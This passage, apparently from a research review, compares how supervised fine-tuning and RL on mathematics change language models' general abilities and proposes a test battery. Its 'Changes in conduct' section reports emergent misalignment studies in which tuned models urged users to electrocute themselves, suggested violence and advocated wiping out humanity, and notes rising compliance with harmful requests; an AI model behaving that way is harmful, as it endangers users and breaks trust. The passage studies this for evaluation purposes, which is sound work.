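| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
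| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL beat both SFT models on eleven of the twelve tests, and it beat the base model on all twelve. Nobody needs an index to see that. The thinking SFT model is the more worrying case for the yardstick. It comes within four points of RL on both AIME papers and MATH-500, yet it lost 27 points on IFEval and 30 on MC-TACO. (Its HaluEval score is so low that it may reflect a lost answer format and not a lost ability, a distinction taken up later.)

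A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Huan and colleagues took General-Reasoner, which others had trained from the same base model using RL on a broader mix of subjects, and trained an SFT counterpart on its data. On the non-reasoning tests, the RL version averages 45.9%, almost the same as the base model's 45.7%, and the SFT version averages 23.3%.

### Recomputing the index

The direction of the contrast is clear, then, but the indices are a poor guide to its size. For the RL model on non-reasoning tests, the relative gains are 182% on CoQA, 9% on MC-TACO, 1% on IFEval and 14% on HaluEval, which average 51.6%. Its mean relative gain in mathematics is 175.9%, so the index is

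100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3,

as printed. Most of this comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0% and a rise of 18 points therefore counts as 182%. Without CoQA the index is 4.6. In ordinary points, the average gain on the three remaining tests is about 4.

The base model's low scores also distort the denominator. The two AIME benchmarks have only 60 problems in total, but they account for nine-tenths of the RL model's relative gain in mathematics.

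A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index, because the formula divides by that gain. The thinking SFT model had a mean relative loss of 65% and improved by 157% in mathematics, giving it a non-reasoning index of −41.2. The ordinary-mode SFT model lost less, 45%, but improved by only 18% in mathematics, so its index is −250.2, about six times worse.

The next table leaves out the test with the lowest base score in each group, which is ACPBench for other reasoning and CoQA for non-reasoning.

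| Group and model | Printed index | Recomputed | Without the lowest-base test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, SFT thinking | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| Other reasoning, SFT ordinary | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 |
| Other reasoning, RL | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 |
| Non-reasoning, SFT thinking | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| Non-reasoning, SFT ordinary | −250.2 | −250.3 | −246.7 |
| Non-reasoning, RL | +29.3 | +29.3 | +4.6 |

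Two of the printed indices for other reasoning don't follow from the published scores, and correcting them reverses the order of RL and thinking SFT. One of the wrong indices, 68.6, is also the thinking model's ACPBench score, so someone may have copied the wrong cell. Two printed averages in the same group are also wrong. The RL model's average should be 51.0, not 60.0, and the ordinary SFT model's should be 44.1, not 45.2. The October 2025 revision still has these errors. They don't affect the individual scores, which are the basis of the case for RL.

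The index can also be positive when a model's average score falls. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has the highest non-reasoning index of any model in the audit, +104.5, but its average across the four tests fell very slightly. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%, while it lost half a point on MC-TACO and nearly two on IFEval. Its parent model also scored zero on both AIME papers, so the formula would divide by zero, and only leaving AIME out reproduces the printed figure.

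The printed non-reasoning index for General-Reasoner's RL version is +38.9, but recalculating it from the published scores gives about −6.5. With the recalculated value, four of the six RL models have a positive index instead of five.

The index measures how much other scores changed per unit of improvement in mathematics, which is useful to know but is the wrong quantity for judging damage. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, have almost the same reported non-reasoning index, −6.7 and −6.8, yet LIMO lost an average of 8% of its parent's scores and DAPO lost 32%. Their indices are similar because DAPO gained much more in mathematics, and the index divides by that gain.

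### The jump on ACPBench

All three tuned models scored between 65% and 69% on ACPBench, compared with 10.7% for the base model. Taken literally, this would mean that a model can learn to plan by training on 47,000 mathematics problems, and that it learns about equally well regardless of the training method.

A simpler explanation is that the base model could already answer many of these questions but didn't do so under the test's prompt. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice part of ACPBench, and the base model's score of 10.7% is lower than random guessing would give even with nine options. Qwen2.5-7B, an older base model half the size, scores 26.8%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scores 64.3% in its ordinary mode, close to the scores of all three mathematics models. Almost any tuning that gets this model to finish with a proper answer seems to bring it to about 65%.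 Giving the base model a few solved examples would be an easy way to test this explanation.

Without ACPBench, there is little evidence that SFT on mathematics partly transfers to other reasoning. Both SFT models improved on GPQA-Diamond, by 13 and 6 points, but got worse at programming and on the healthcare exams. The RL model still gained on all three, by 9.5 points on average.

The base model's score also depends on the evaluation set-up in tests other than ACPBench. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3-14B-Base with a different set-up from Huan and colleagues. They got 77.8% on MATH-500 where Huan and colleagues got 60.4%, and 54.7% on HaluEval against 35.7%. These differences of 17 and 19 points are larger than most of the RL model's gains outside mathematics. They don't undermine the comparison between RL and SFT, since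 all those models were given the same tests, but any estimate of how much RL on mathematics improved general ability could change a lot with a different set-up.

### How far fine-tuning moved the model

Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to *drift*, arguing that SFT changes the model more than RL does, including in places unrelated to mathematics. They measured drift in three ways.

To measure internal drift, they recorded the network's activity at every layer and used principal component analysis to reduce it to the two directions of greatest variation. They then averaged the positions over all layers and calculated how far this average had moved from the base model's.

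KL divergence measures drift in the output. It is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities diverge. The KL divergence between the ordinary SFT model and the base model was 0.372 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval. Between the RL model and the base model, it was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval.

They also had each tuned model write answers and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 10.6 places for the ordinary SFT model and 0.98 for RL. In one example, a request for a resignation email, 14 tokens shifted in the RL model's answer and 158 in an SFT model's, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively" that are common in long mathematical reasoning. The SFT answer was also far longer and repeated itself for about 3,000 tokens, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast.

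It is fairly well established here that RL drifts less than SFT, even though the RL reward did not include the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. However, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was fifty times higher for SFT. Such settings are common for each method, but part of the difference in drift could come from them rather than from the type of training.

It is harder to show that drift causes the losses. On non-reasoning inputs, the internal shift was 36.9 for RL, 38.2 for thinking SFT and 113.7 for ordinary SFT. RL and thinking SFT had similar shifts, but their average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. Ordinary SFT had three times the shift of thinking SFT but scored higher, at 29.0%. In the audit, DAPO-Qwen-32B shifted only 1.1 but lost far more than LIMO-32B, which shifted 7.5. Measuring drift therefore can't replace testing the abilities a team cares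 about.

The proposed cause has also changed. The revised ICML 2026 abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies *on-policy* training as the key, meaning training on text the model itself writes, whether the method is RL or supervised. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT did best when most of the training solutions came from an RL-trained version of the model.

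### Smaller models and the same 47,000 problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same problems and teacher model and trained for one pass. Four of their five tests outside mathematics were new.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
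| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

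RL again did better than SFT on every test, so the direction of the difference holds for three parent models. But this experiment closely copies the original recipe, including the learning rates, so it can't show that the difference would hold with other data or longer training.

The size of the transfer varies a lot between models. On the five tests outside mathematics, RL raised the 4B model's average by 9.9 points, mostly because of CommonsenseQA. Those questions have five options, so the base model's 20.1% is chance level. The older Qwen2.5-7B scores 77.6% on the same test without any tuning. RL on mathematics lowered that score slightly and raised the model's five-test average by only 1.9 points. When a model's scores already reflect its general knowledge before tuning, RL on mathematics seems to preserve that knowledge more than add to it.

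The score losses from SFT are just as uneven. The 4B model's average fell by 5.4 points, almost entirely because of SciQ, a set of school science questions. The 7B model lost 47 points on CommonsenseQA and between 2 and 8 on each of the other benchmarks.

Shi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of RL's gains. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, they identified 50 patterns of internal activity in the 4B model that were stronger after RL on all five tests. Amplifying these patterns in the base model, with no further training, corrected 36% of its errors on the selected CommonsenseQA questions. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge. That is probably right, but the way the questions were selected makes the result look stronger than it is. The base model was wrong on every one of them, so changing its answers could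 only help, and choosing at random among the other four options would correct a quarter of them.

### Longer training and different data

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models for one and a half passes through the data, which Ren and colleagues suspected was too short. Ren and colleagues tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode. After one pass, their results were much like those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics, little gain on some other reasoning tests, and a loss on IFEval. They then kept training for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics dipped early and then rose above the base model's. By the end, IFEval had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%, and HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8%.

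This is roughly the reverse of what Jin and colleagues saw in GeneralPoints, where OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and then declined. Long solutions are harder to imitate than short equations, which may be why the benefit comes late here. Repetition mattered as well as the number of updates. With 640 updates of equal size, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

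The recovery depended on the training data and the model's size. After training on short, human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the 14B model scored 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, well below the base model, and even its MATH-500 score fell slightly. A 1.7B model trained on the long solutions that had helped the 14B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark.

When Ren and colleagues compared SFT with RL on the same problems and with the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. They warn that the two runs didn't use equal computation and that RL is sensitive to its settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that SFT is better. But it does make the original contrast look specific to short SFT runs on a teacher's solutions. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view that on-policy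 training is the key to generalization, since the SFT solutions came from another model and the gains still generalized.

RL also has limits. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared many openly released RL models with their base models and trained their own models with RL on single domains. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to their training data, but these gains generalised inconsistently and could vanish in domains that require a different pattern of reasoning.

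Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, again with long solutions. The game teaches arithmetic search and almost no other mathematics. The model's MATH-500 score still rose from 77.8% to 91.5%, compared with 82.4% after training on real mathematics problems with the exploratory reasoning removed. So a model can gain 14 points on a mathematics benchmark without learning much mathematics. It probably learned to try an approach, check it and go back, and that habit also helped on science questions, where its score rose by 9 points. Its IFEval score fell by 3 points.

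The same habit may also make a model less safe. After eight passes through the long mathematics solutions, the 14B model scored higher than its base on all nine benchmarks of mathematics, other reasoning and general ability, but it also became considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Phrases that justify answering, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% for a model trained on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning.

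## Choosing a battery of tests for general ability

A mathematics score doesn't measure a model's other abilities, so an evaluator needs a *test battery*, a fixed set of tests from several task families, such as code and translation, to judge general ability. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard battery, and papers that report on "general ability" after fine-tuning are often based on quite different tests.

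### What recent papers count as general

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 SFT models with their parent models. Eight of the SFT models specialise in mathematics and eight in code. Tang and colleagues tuned the other three themselves, on 40,000 English meal descriptions, to estimate carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy.

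Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, tuned small chat models on one task at a time: iGSM (synthetic grade-school mathematics), MedCalc (medical calculations) or IFEval. They averaged six other scores to measure general ability. Jo used only MMLU to test the general knowledge of the survey and *Family Feud* models.

The table shows what ordinary SFT did in each case. The figures for Wang and colleagues are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

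| Paper | Tuned on | Counted as general | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Mathematics | IFEval; format limits on mathematics problems (MathIF); answering in the right language (MGSM) | −18.6, −28.8 and −40.4 points |
| Tang and colleagues | Code | IFEval; a limit on comment lines; reading in English and in French; CoQA; ACPBench | −29.9, −12.4, −23.6, −14.8, −33.7 and −11.1 points |
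| Tang and colleagues | Nutrition | Answering in the user's language; noticing that a request isn't about food | −75.4 and −76.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues | iGSM | MMLU-Pro, four code scores, Countdown | Average from 57.1% to 1.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | MedCalc | The same six | Average from 57.1% to 2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | IFEval | The same six | Average from 57.1% to 51.6% |
| Jo | Surveys | MMLU | Down in almost all of 15 subjects |
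| Jo | *Family Feud* | MMLU | Up in all 15 subjects |

Whether a test counts as general depends on the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues treat IFEval as a trained task, so the rise in their model's score from 39.8% to 69.4% after SFT means that training worked. Tang and colleagues, like Huan and colleagues, treat it as a test of general ability, so the fall in the average score of Tang's coding models from 75.0% to 45.1% means that the models forgot something.

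The same test can change roles within a paper. Wang and colleagues also ran IFEval on a model tuned on iGSM at a low learning rate, and the model's score dropped from 39.8% to 29.2%. They leave this loss out of their general average because they class IFEval as a trained domain throughout.

### What goes into an average

Tang and colleagues report that SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average, which is the unweighted mean of the eleven drops in the table. Two of these drops come from the three nutrition models and make up 42% of the total loss. Without them, the average drop is 23.7 points.

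The two nutrition tests also measure something narrower than their names suggest. Both look for phrases such as "contributes about" in the response, which indicate that the model answered in English or estimated nutrients for something that isn't a meal. For example, one model assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!". MGSM consists of word problems in ten languages, but the score here records only whether the model used the right language's word for "answer", regardless of whether its solution was correct. These failures matter to users, but they are evidence of how the model answers and little evidence of whether it still understands a language such as French.

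Four of the six scores in the average used by Wang and colleagues are for code. Two of the four, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, mainly add stricter unit tests to problems from HumanEval and MBPP. When they tuned the model on iGSM at a tenth of the usual learning rate, MMLU-Pro fell by 8.6 points and the code scores by 3.5 on average, while Countdown fell from 22.5% to 0.4%. The plain average of the six scores fell by 7.5 points. If the four code scores are first averaged into one, and that score is then averaged with MMLU-Pro and Countdown, the drop is 11.4 points.

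They also report an "overall average" that combines the trained task with the six general scores. All six general scores fell, but the same model's overall average rose from 51.5% to 55.8% because its score on iGSM, the trained task, rose by 75 points.

### Two methods for keeping general ability

Both papers propose a way to reduce forgetting, and the choice of tests affects how good each method looks.

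In *SFT-as-context*, the tuned model answers first, and its parent then reads the question and that answer and writes the final response, with no further training. On AIME 2024 the pair scored 53.8%, compared with 56.0% for the SFT models and 11.3% for the parents. On general tests, it stayed within 2.2 points of the parents on average. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. On nutrition, the parents' average error hardly changed when they reread their own answers (from 35.3 to 36.6), but it fell to 18.4 when they read the SFT models' answers. The method doesn't reduce the tuned model's forgetting, so these scores should be reported as results for the pair, not for the tuned model.

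MathIF is the most useful test in that paper because each request needs both a skill the model was fine-tuned on and one it already had, such as solving a math problem without using capital letters. After SFT, the share of correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the share of responses that met the format limits fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. Tang and colleagues also counted responses that did both, and for s1.1-32B that share fell from 31.9% to 17.6%. A user who needs both is worse off after the fine-tuning, and nobody could work that out from the two separate averages.

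*Anchored Learning*, the method of Wang and colleagues, first makes an ordinary SFT copy of the parent. It then starts again from the parent and trains towards a target that lies between the current model and the SFT copy. With probabilities, the target is

q = (1 − α) p_current + α p_SFT,

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. After each round the target moves, because the current model has moved. (By default the method mixes the model's raw scores for each token in the same way, before converting them to probabilities.) After five rounds on iGSM, the model scored 93.6% on the trained task and kept a general average of 53.3%, where the parent had 57.1% and ordinary SFT left 1.7%.

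Cutting the learning rate to a tenth, without the anchor, achieves most of that recovery, bringing the general average to 49.6% with 93.0% on iGSM. The theory behind the method doesn't quite explain the rest. If the model matched every target exactly, the parent's share of the mixture after five rounds would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and the model would be almost identical to the SFT copy. But the derivation covers only the prompts in the tuning data, and the general scores come from other prompts.

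Tang and colleagues didn't apply their method to RL models because RL had lowered IFEval scores by only 0.2 points on average across 11 models. This agrees with other evidence that RL causes less forgetting, but all 11 started from distilled reasoning models that scored only 37% or 59% on IFEval. SFT may already have removed some of the instruction-following ability that IFEval measures.

### Whether one OOD result predicts another

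One OOD test would be enough if a good result on it reliably meant good results on the others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this for natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo 2, on at most 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested the models on seven other inference datasets. They removed examples labelled "neutral", which left two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

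After tuning on SNLI, OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled words. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 69.6% on PAWS. On SciTail, which comes from science exams, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo 2 scored 60.7%. An evaluator who used only PAWS or only SciTail would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model did better on the other.

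Single scores like these mix several causes, since a larger model tends to do better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through its own fine-tuning run. Even then, two OOD scores may rise together simply because the model is learning the task. To remove that effect they used a *partial correlation*:

1. At each checkpoint t, record the ID score and the score on each OOD test.
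2. For each OOD test, fit a function f that predicts its score from the ID score.
3. Calculate the residual, e_t = (OOD score at t) − f(ID score at t). It is positive when the model does better on that test than its ID score would suggest.
4. Correlate the residuals of one OOD test with those of another.

Here is an invented run with five checkpoints, in which f is a straight line fitted by least squares.

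| ID score | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 60 | 54 | 55 | −1 | 57 | 54 | +3 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| 80 | 64 | 65 | −1 | 61 | 62 | −1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 65 | 66 | −1 |

The two tests look closely related, with an ordinary correlation of 0.84. The residuals have a mean of zero, so their correlation is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

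−14 / √(14 × 24) = −0.76.

Once the ID score is accounted for, the checkpoints that do unusually well on A tend to do unusually badly on B.

In the real runs, Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The partial correlation between two datasets could be positive in one model and negative in another, and neither larger models nor a different tuning set made the correlations consistently stronger.

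However, the experiment covers only one task, very small tuning sets and three runs per setting, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. Some of the inconsistency may also be noise. With 128 tuning examples, OPT's average accuracy on the WNLI dataset stayed between 49.9% and 52.2% at every model size, close to chance. When a model guesses throughout a run, its residuals are mostly random, so the sign of their correlation with anything else can change by chance. This objection applies less to the largest OLMo 2 model, which scored well above chance on most of the datasets. The results are good evidence against relying on one OOD test, and weaker evidence that OOD scores are unrelated.

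### The case for a single general factor

Researchers who compare many models with one another have found something much tidier. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a few numbers can summarise most of the scores. The usual method is factor analysis, in which, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the models play the part of people taking an exam and the tasks are the questions. With one factor, the standardised score of model i on test j is

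z_ij = λ_j g_i + u_ij,

where g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is the test's *loading* (how strongly it reflects general ability), and u_ij is whatever is specific to that model on that test. The factor then explains a share λ_j² of the variation in test j.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a general factor that explains 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the factor explains 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer also converts the factor into a capability index from 0 to 100, on which GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scores 100.

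Other studies find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) finds three, which roughly correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but also reports leftover links between particular tests, such as a negative one between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. It contrasts its single-factor result with the observational scaling work of Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used several components to describe existing models' scores. Still, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the three-factor study and 0.73 in the study of 12 tests. Both are high enough that a long battery seems wasteful.

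Mathematics had the highest loading of the 12 tests in the 2023 study, at 0.96, so it may be about the best single indicator of general ability among models as released.

### Why the factor doesn't carry over to a fine-tuning run

The factor describes differences between models, and those differences have causes that are mostly absent from a fine-tuning run. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers aim at the same benchmarks. When Krakauer looked only at models released since September 2024, the first component explained 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, down from 92% in 2023 and early 2024. (The recent group contained only four models, so the decline is no more than suggestive.)

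Wang and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct show how the two kinds of comparison can lead to different conclusions. "After" means after SFT on iGSM at the low learning rate.

| Size | iGSM before | iGSM after | General average before | General average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 14.4% | 95.4% | 45.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 billion | 18.4% | 93.0% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| 7 billion | 22.8% | 97.0% | 67.4% | 59.2% |

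Before tuning, the correlation between iGSM score and general average is above 0.99, though this is based on only three models. Each extra point on iGSM goes with about 2.6 extra points on the general average. This relation did not hold during fine-tuning, when the middle model gained 75 points on iGSM and its general average fell by 7.5 points. Under the earlier relation, the average would have risen by almost 200 points, which is impossible.

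In the formula, a larger model has a higher g, which raises both scores. Tuning on iGSM mostly raises u for iGSM, the part that no other test shares, and may also lower g or the specific parts of other scores.

Adding tuned models to the comparison may not reveal the problem. Suppose four parent models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 30, 45, 60 and 75 on law. Tuning each one on mathematics raises its mathematics score by 10 points and lowers its law score by 2. The correlation between mathematics and law scores across all eight models is still 0.96, even though tuning moved the two scores in opposite directions.

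The general factor remains useful for choosing a parent model or for guessing a missing benchmark score. A single test can also reveal a general collapse, such as when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 3.1% or less on all six general tests after ordinary SFT on iGSM. The battery is meant to detect losses that are smaller or affect only some abilities.

### Changes in conduct

A model can keep its abilities and still behave badly. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it with bad advice,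 reinforcement learning, and even training examples that look harmless individually.

It differs from the increase in compliance that Ren and colleagues saw after long mathematics training, because it can occur when the user wants nothing harmful. It can also occur in a model that still writes well. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a narrow fine-tuning run made 27.7% of answers broadly misaligned, while the average coherence score was still 85.9. This model would probably have passed a quick fluency check, although coherence is a much weaker requirement than ability.

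One test of conduct isn't enough either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a handful of prompts can easily miss it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the misaligned share of answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised the MASK score to 79.4%, well above the original, but 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

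Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to replace the single misalignment rate with a profile of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items, compared with the fifty or fewer prompts that are common in this work. They tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and took four precautions:

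- They compared every tuned model with its parent on the same prompts.
- They removed prompts from the subject of the tuning data. A request for malware, for example, doesn't count for a model tuned on insecure code.
- For 12 of the 13 datasets, they tuned a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly became misaligned, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning as such caused the effect.
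- They measured capability, coherence and refusal separately, since a confused model can give a harmful answer by mistake.

Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had very different profiles. These profiles are less certain than the number of items suggests, because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run and other language models judged the answers. Earlier work had found that the overall rate varies a good deal with the judge and the threshold. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different families and tested several thresholds.

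Methods for preserving ability can also fail to preserve conduct, such as refusing harmful requests. In SFT-as-context, the parent model reads the fine-tuned model's answer and writes the final response. This method recovered 94% of the losses on general ability in Tang and colleagues' SFT models. They also applied it to seven models that others had altered to remove their refusals. The altered models complied with 71% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 17% for their parents. With SFT-as-context, the figure was still 62%.

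### Building the battery

The grade-school team should base its battery on the abilities that users of the parent model rely on, with at least two tests in different formats for each family of abilities. If Jo's survey model were tested only on multiple-choice questions, for example, it might seem to have lost knowledge, even though its answers to open questions hardly changed.

| Family | First test | Second test, in another format |
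|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU law and medicine, with lettered options | Open questions on the same subjects |
| Reading | CoQA, questions in a conversation | SQuAD2.0, which includes questions the passage can't answer |
| Code | HumanEval+, short functions | LiveCodeBench, longer programming problems |
| Other languages | Translation in both directions | FQuAD2.0, reading in French |
| Planning | ACPBench, yes/no | ACPBench, multiple choice |
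| Instruction following | IFEval | Format limits added to reading questions |
| Writing | Short stories | Jokes |
| Conduct | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones | Neutral open questions, scored for several behaviours |

The team should also add a test that combines math and instruction following, as MathIF does, such as held-out word problems that ask for a reply without capital letters. They should leave its score out of the general average because the test uses the trained skill.

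Each test should also be of a difficulty that puts the parent's score well above chance and well below 100%. Tang and colleagues' coding parents averaged 95.9% on CoQA, so their scores could fall a long way but could hardly rise. A high chance level can make a large loss look mild. On the yes/no version of ACPBench, where guessing gives 50%, the average fell from 77.0% to 65.9% after SFT, so the models lost 11 of the 27 points they had above chance.

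The team then uses the coverage sheet to find and remove test items that share a subject or task with the tuning data. It can follow the rule from EMERGE, in which Domingues and colleagues assigned every item to one of 15 subject areas, removed the items that matched the tuning data, and dropped a behaviour for that dataset if fewer than 100 items remained.

Two tests that use the same problems, such as HumanEval and HumanEval+, should count as one test. A high correlation between two tests across released models isn't a good enough reason to drop one, since their scores may still diverge during fine-tuning. For the summary figure, the team can average within each family and then across families, as long as it also reports each family's change. The team should report conduct separately, because a ten-point gain on code doesn't make up for a model starting to recommend violence.

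All of these choices should be final before the team sees a score from the tuned model. That includes the version of each test, the prompts, the scoring rules and the weights. Jo notes that choosing benchmarks creates a selection problem, and the problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on general ability, and chance alone decides whether each of ten independent tests goes up or down. The probability that at least three go up is

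1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 0.945.

A team that picks its tests after seeing the results can almost always report gains on three "general" benchmarks. A team with a fixed battery may still want to add a test later, perhaps because a user complains that the model has become worse at telling jokes. It should report that test separately as an addition and include it in the fixed battery for the next run.

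## Telling a lost ability from a lost answer format

When a test in the battery shows a large drop, the team still has to find out what the model lost. A scoring program usually accepts only answers in a particular form, such as "yes" or a number after "Final Answer", so a model that has changed its answer format can lose most of its points without losing any knowledge.

### How a capable model gets a low score

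Often the model keeps using the format of its fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues' classifiers responded to writing tasks with labels, and MetaMath ended its answer to a yes/no question with a number. A model may also ignore a new instruction and follow the rule it was trained on. Lin and colleagues' fake environment detects this.

Huan and colleagues print two answers from an SFT model that illustrate other causes. One prompt was to find how many "treeks" weigh as much as one "squig" and to give the result after the words "Final Answer". The model found the correct number, 3, and checked it several times, but it finished with "answer is 3" instead of the requested line. A program that searches for that line might mark the answer wrong, although a person would mark it correct.

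The other was the request for a resignation email, which also told the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The model broke this rule by beginning "Okay, so I need to write an email". It then restated the rule correctly and made a reasonable plan for the email, listing what a polite resignation should contain. But it never wrote the email, and instead repeated itself until the output stopped mid-sentence.

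### What guessing would earn on HaluEval

Scores on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content, fell from 35.7% for the base model to 2.3% and 3.3% for the two SFT models, one of the largest drops in Huan and colleagues' comparison.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the *HaluEval* test from pairs of genuine and fake answers. In one example, a passage says drivers can reach a scenic road from U.S. Highway 60, and the fake answer is U.S. Highway 70. The evaluator shows the model one of the two answers at random, and the model judges whether it contains made-up content. The *HaluEval* guide for EvalScope, an evaluation program, gives the expected output as YES or NO.

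Random guessing therefore scores about 50%, as does always answering "yes" or always answering "no". A model fooled by every fake would also score about 50%, because it would still accept the genuine answers.

Huan and colleagues averaged accuracy over three HaluEval tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt. (Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, used only the question-answering task, so HaluEval scores from different papers aren't always comparable.) Huan and colleagues don't state how they counted outputs that contained neither a yes nor a no, but one can work out roughly how many there must have been. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

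score = (share of answers that are readable) × (accuracy on the readable ones).

If the readable answers are at least as accurate as guessing, the readable share can be at most twice the score.

| Model | HaluEval score | Readable answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 35.7% | 71.4% |
| SFT, thinking | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| SFT, ordinary | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| RL | 40.7% | 81.4% |

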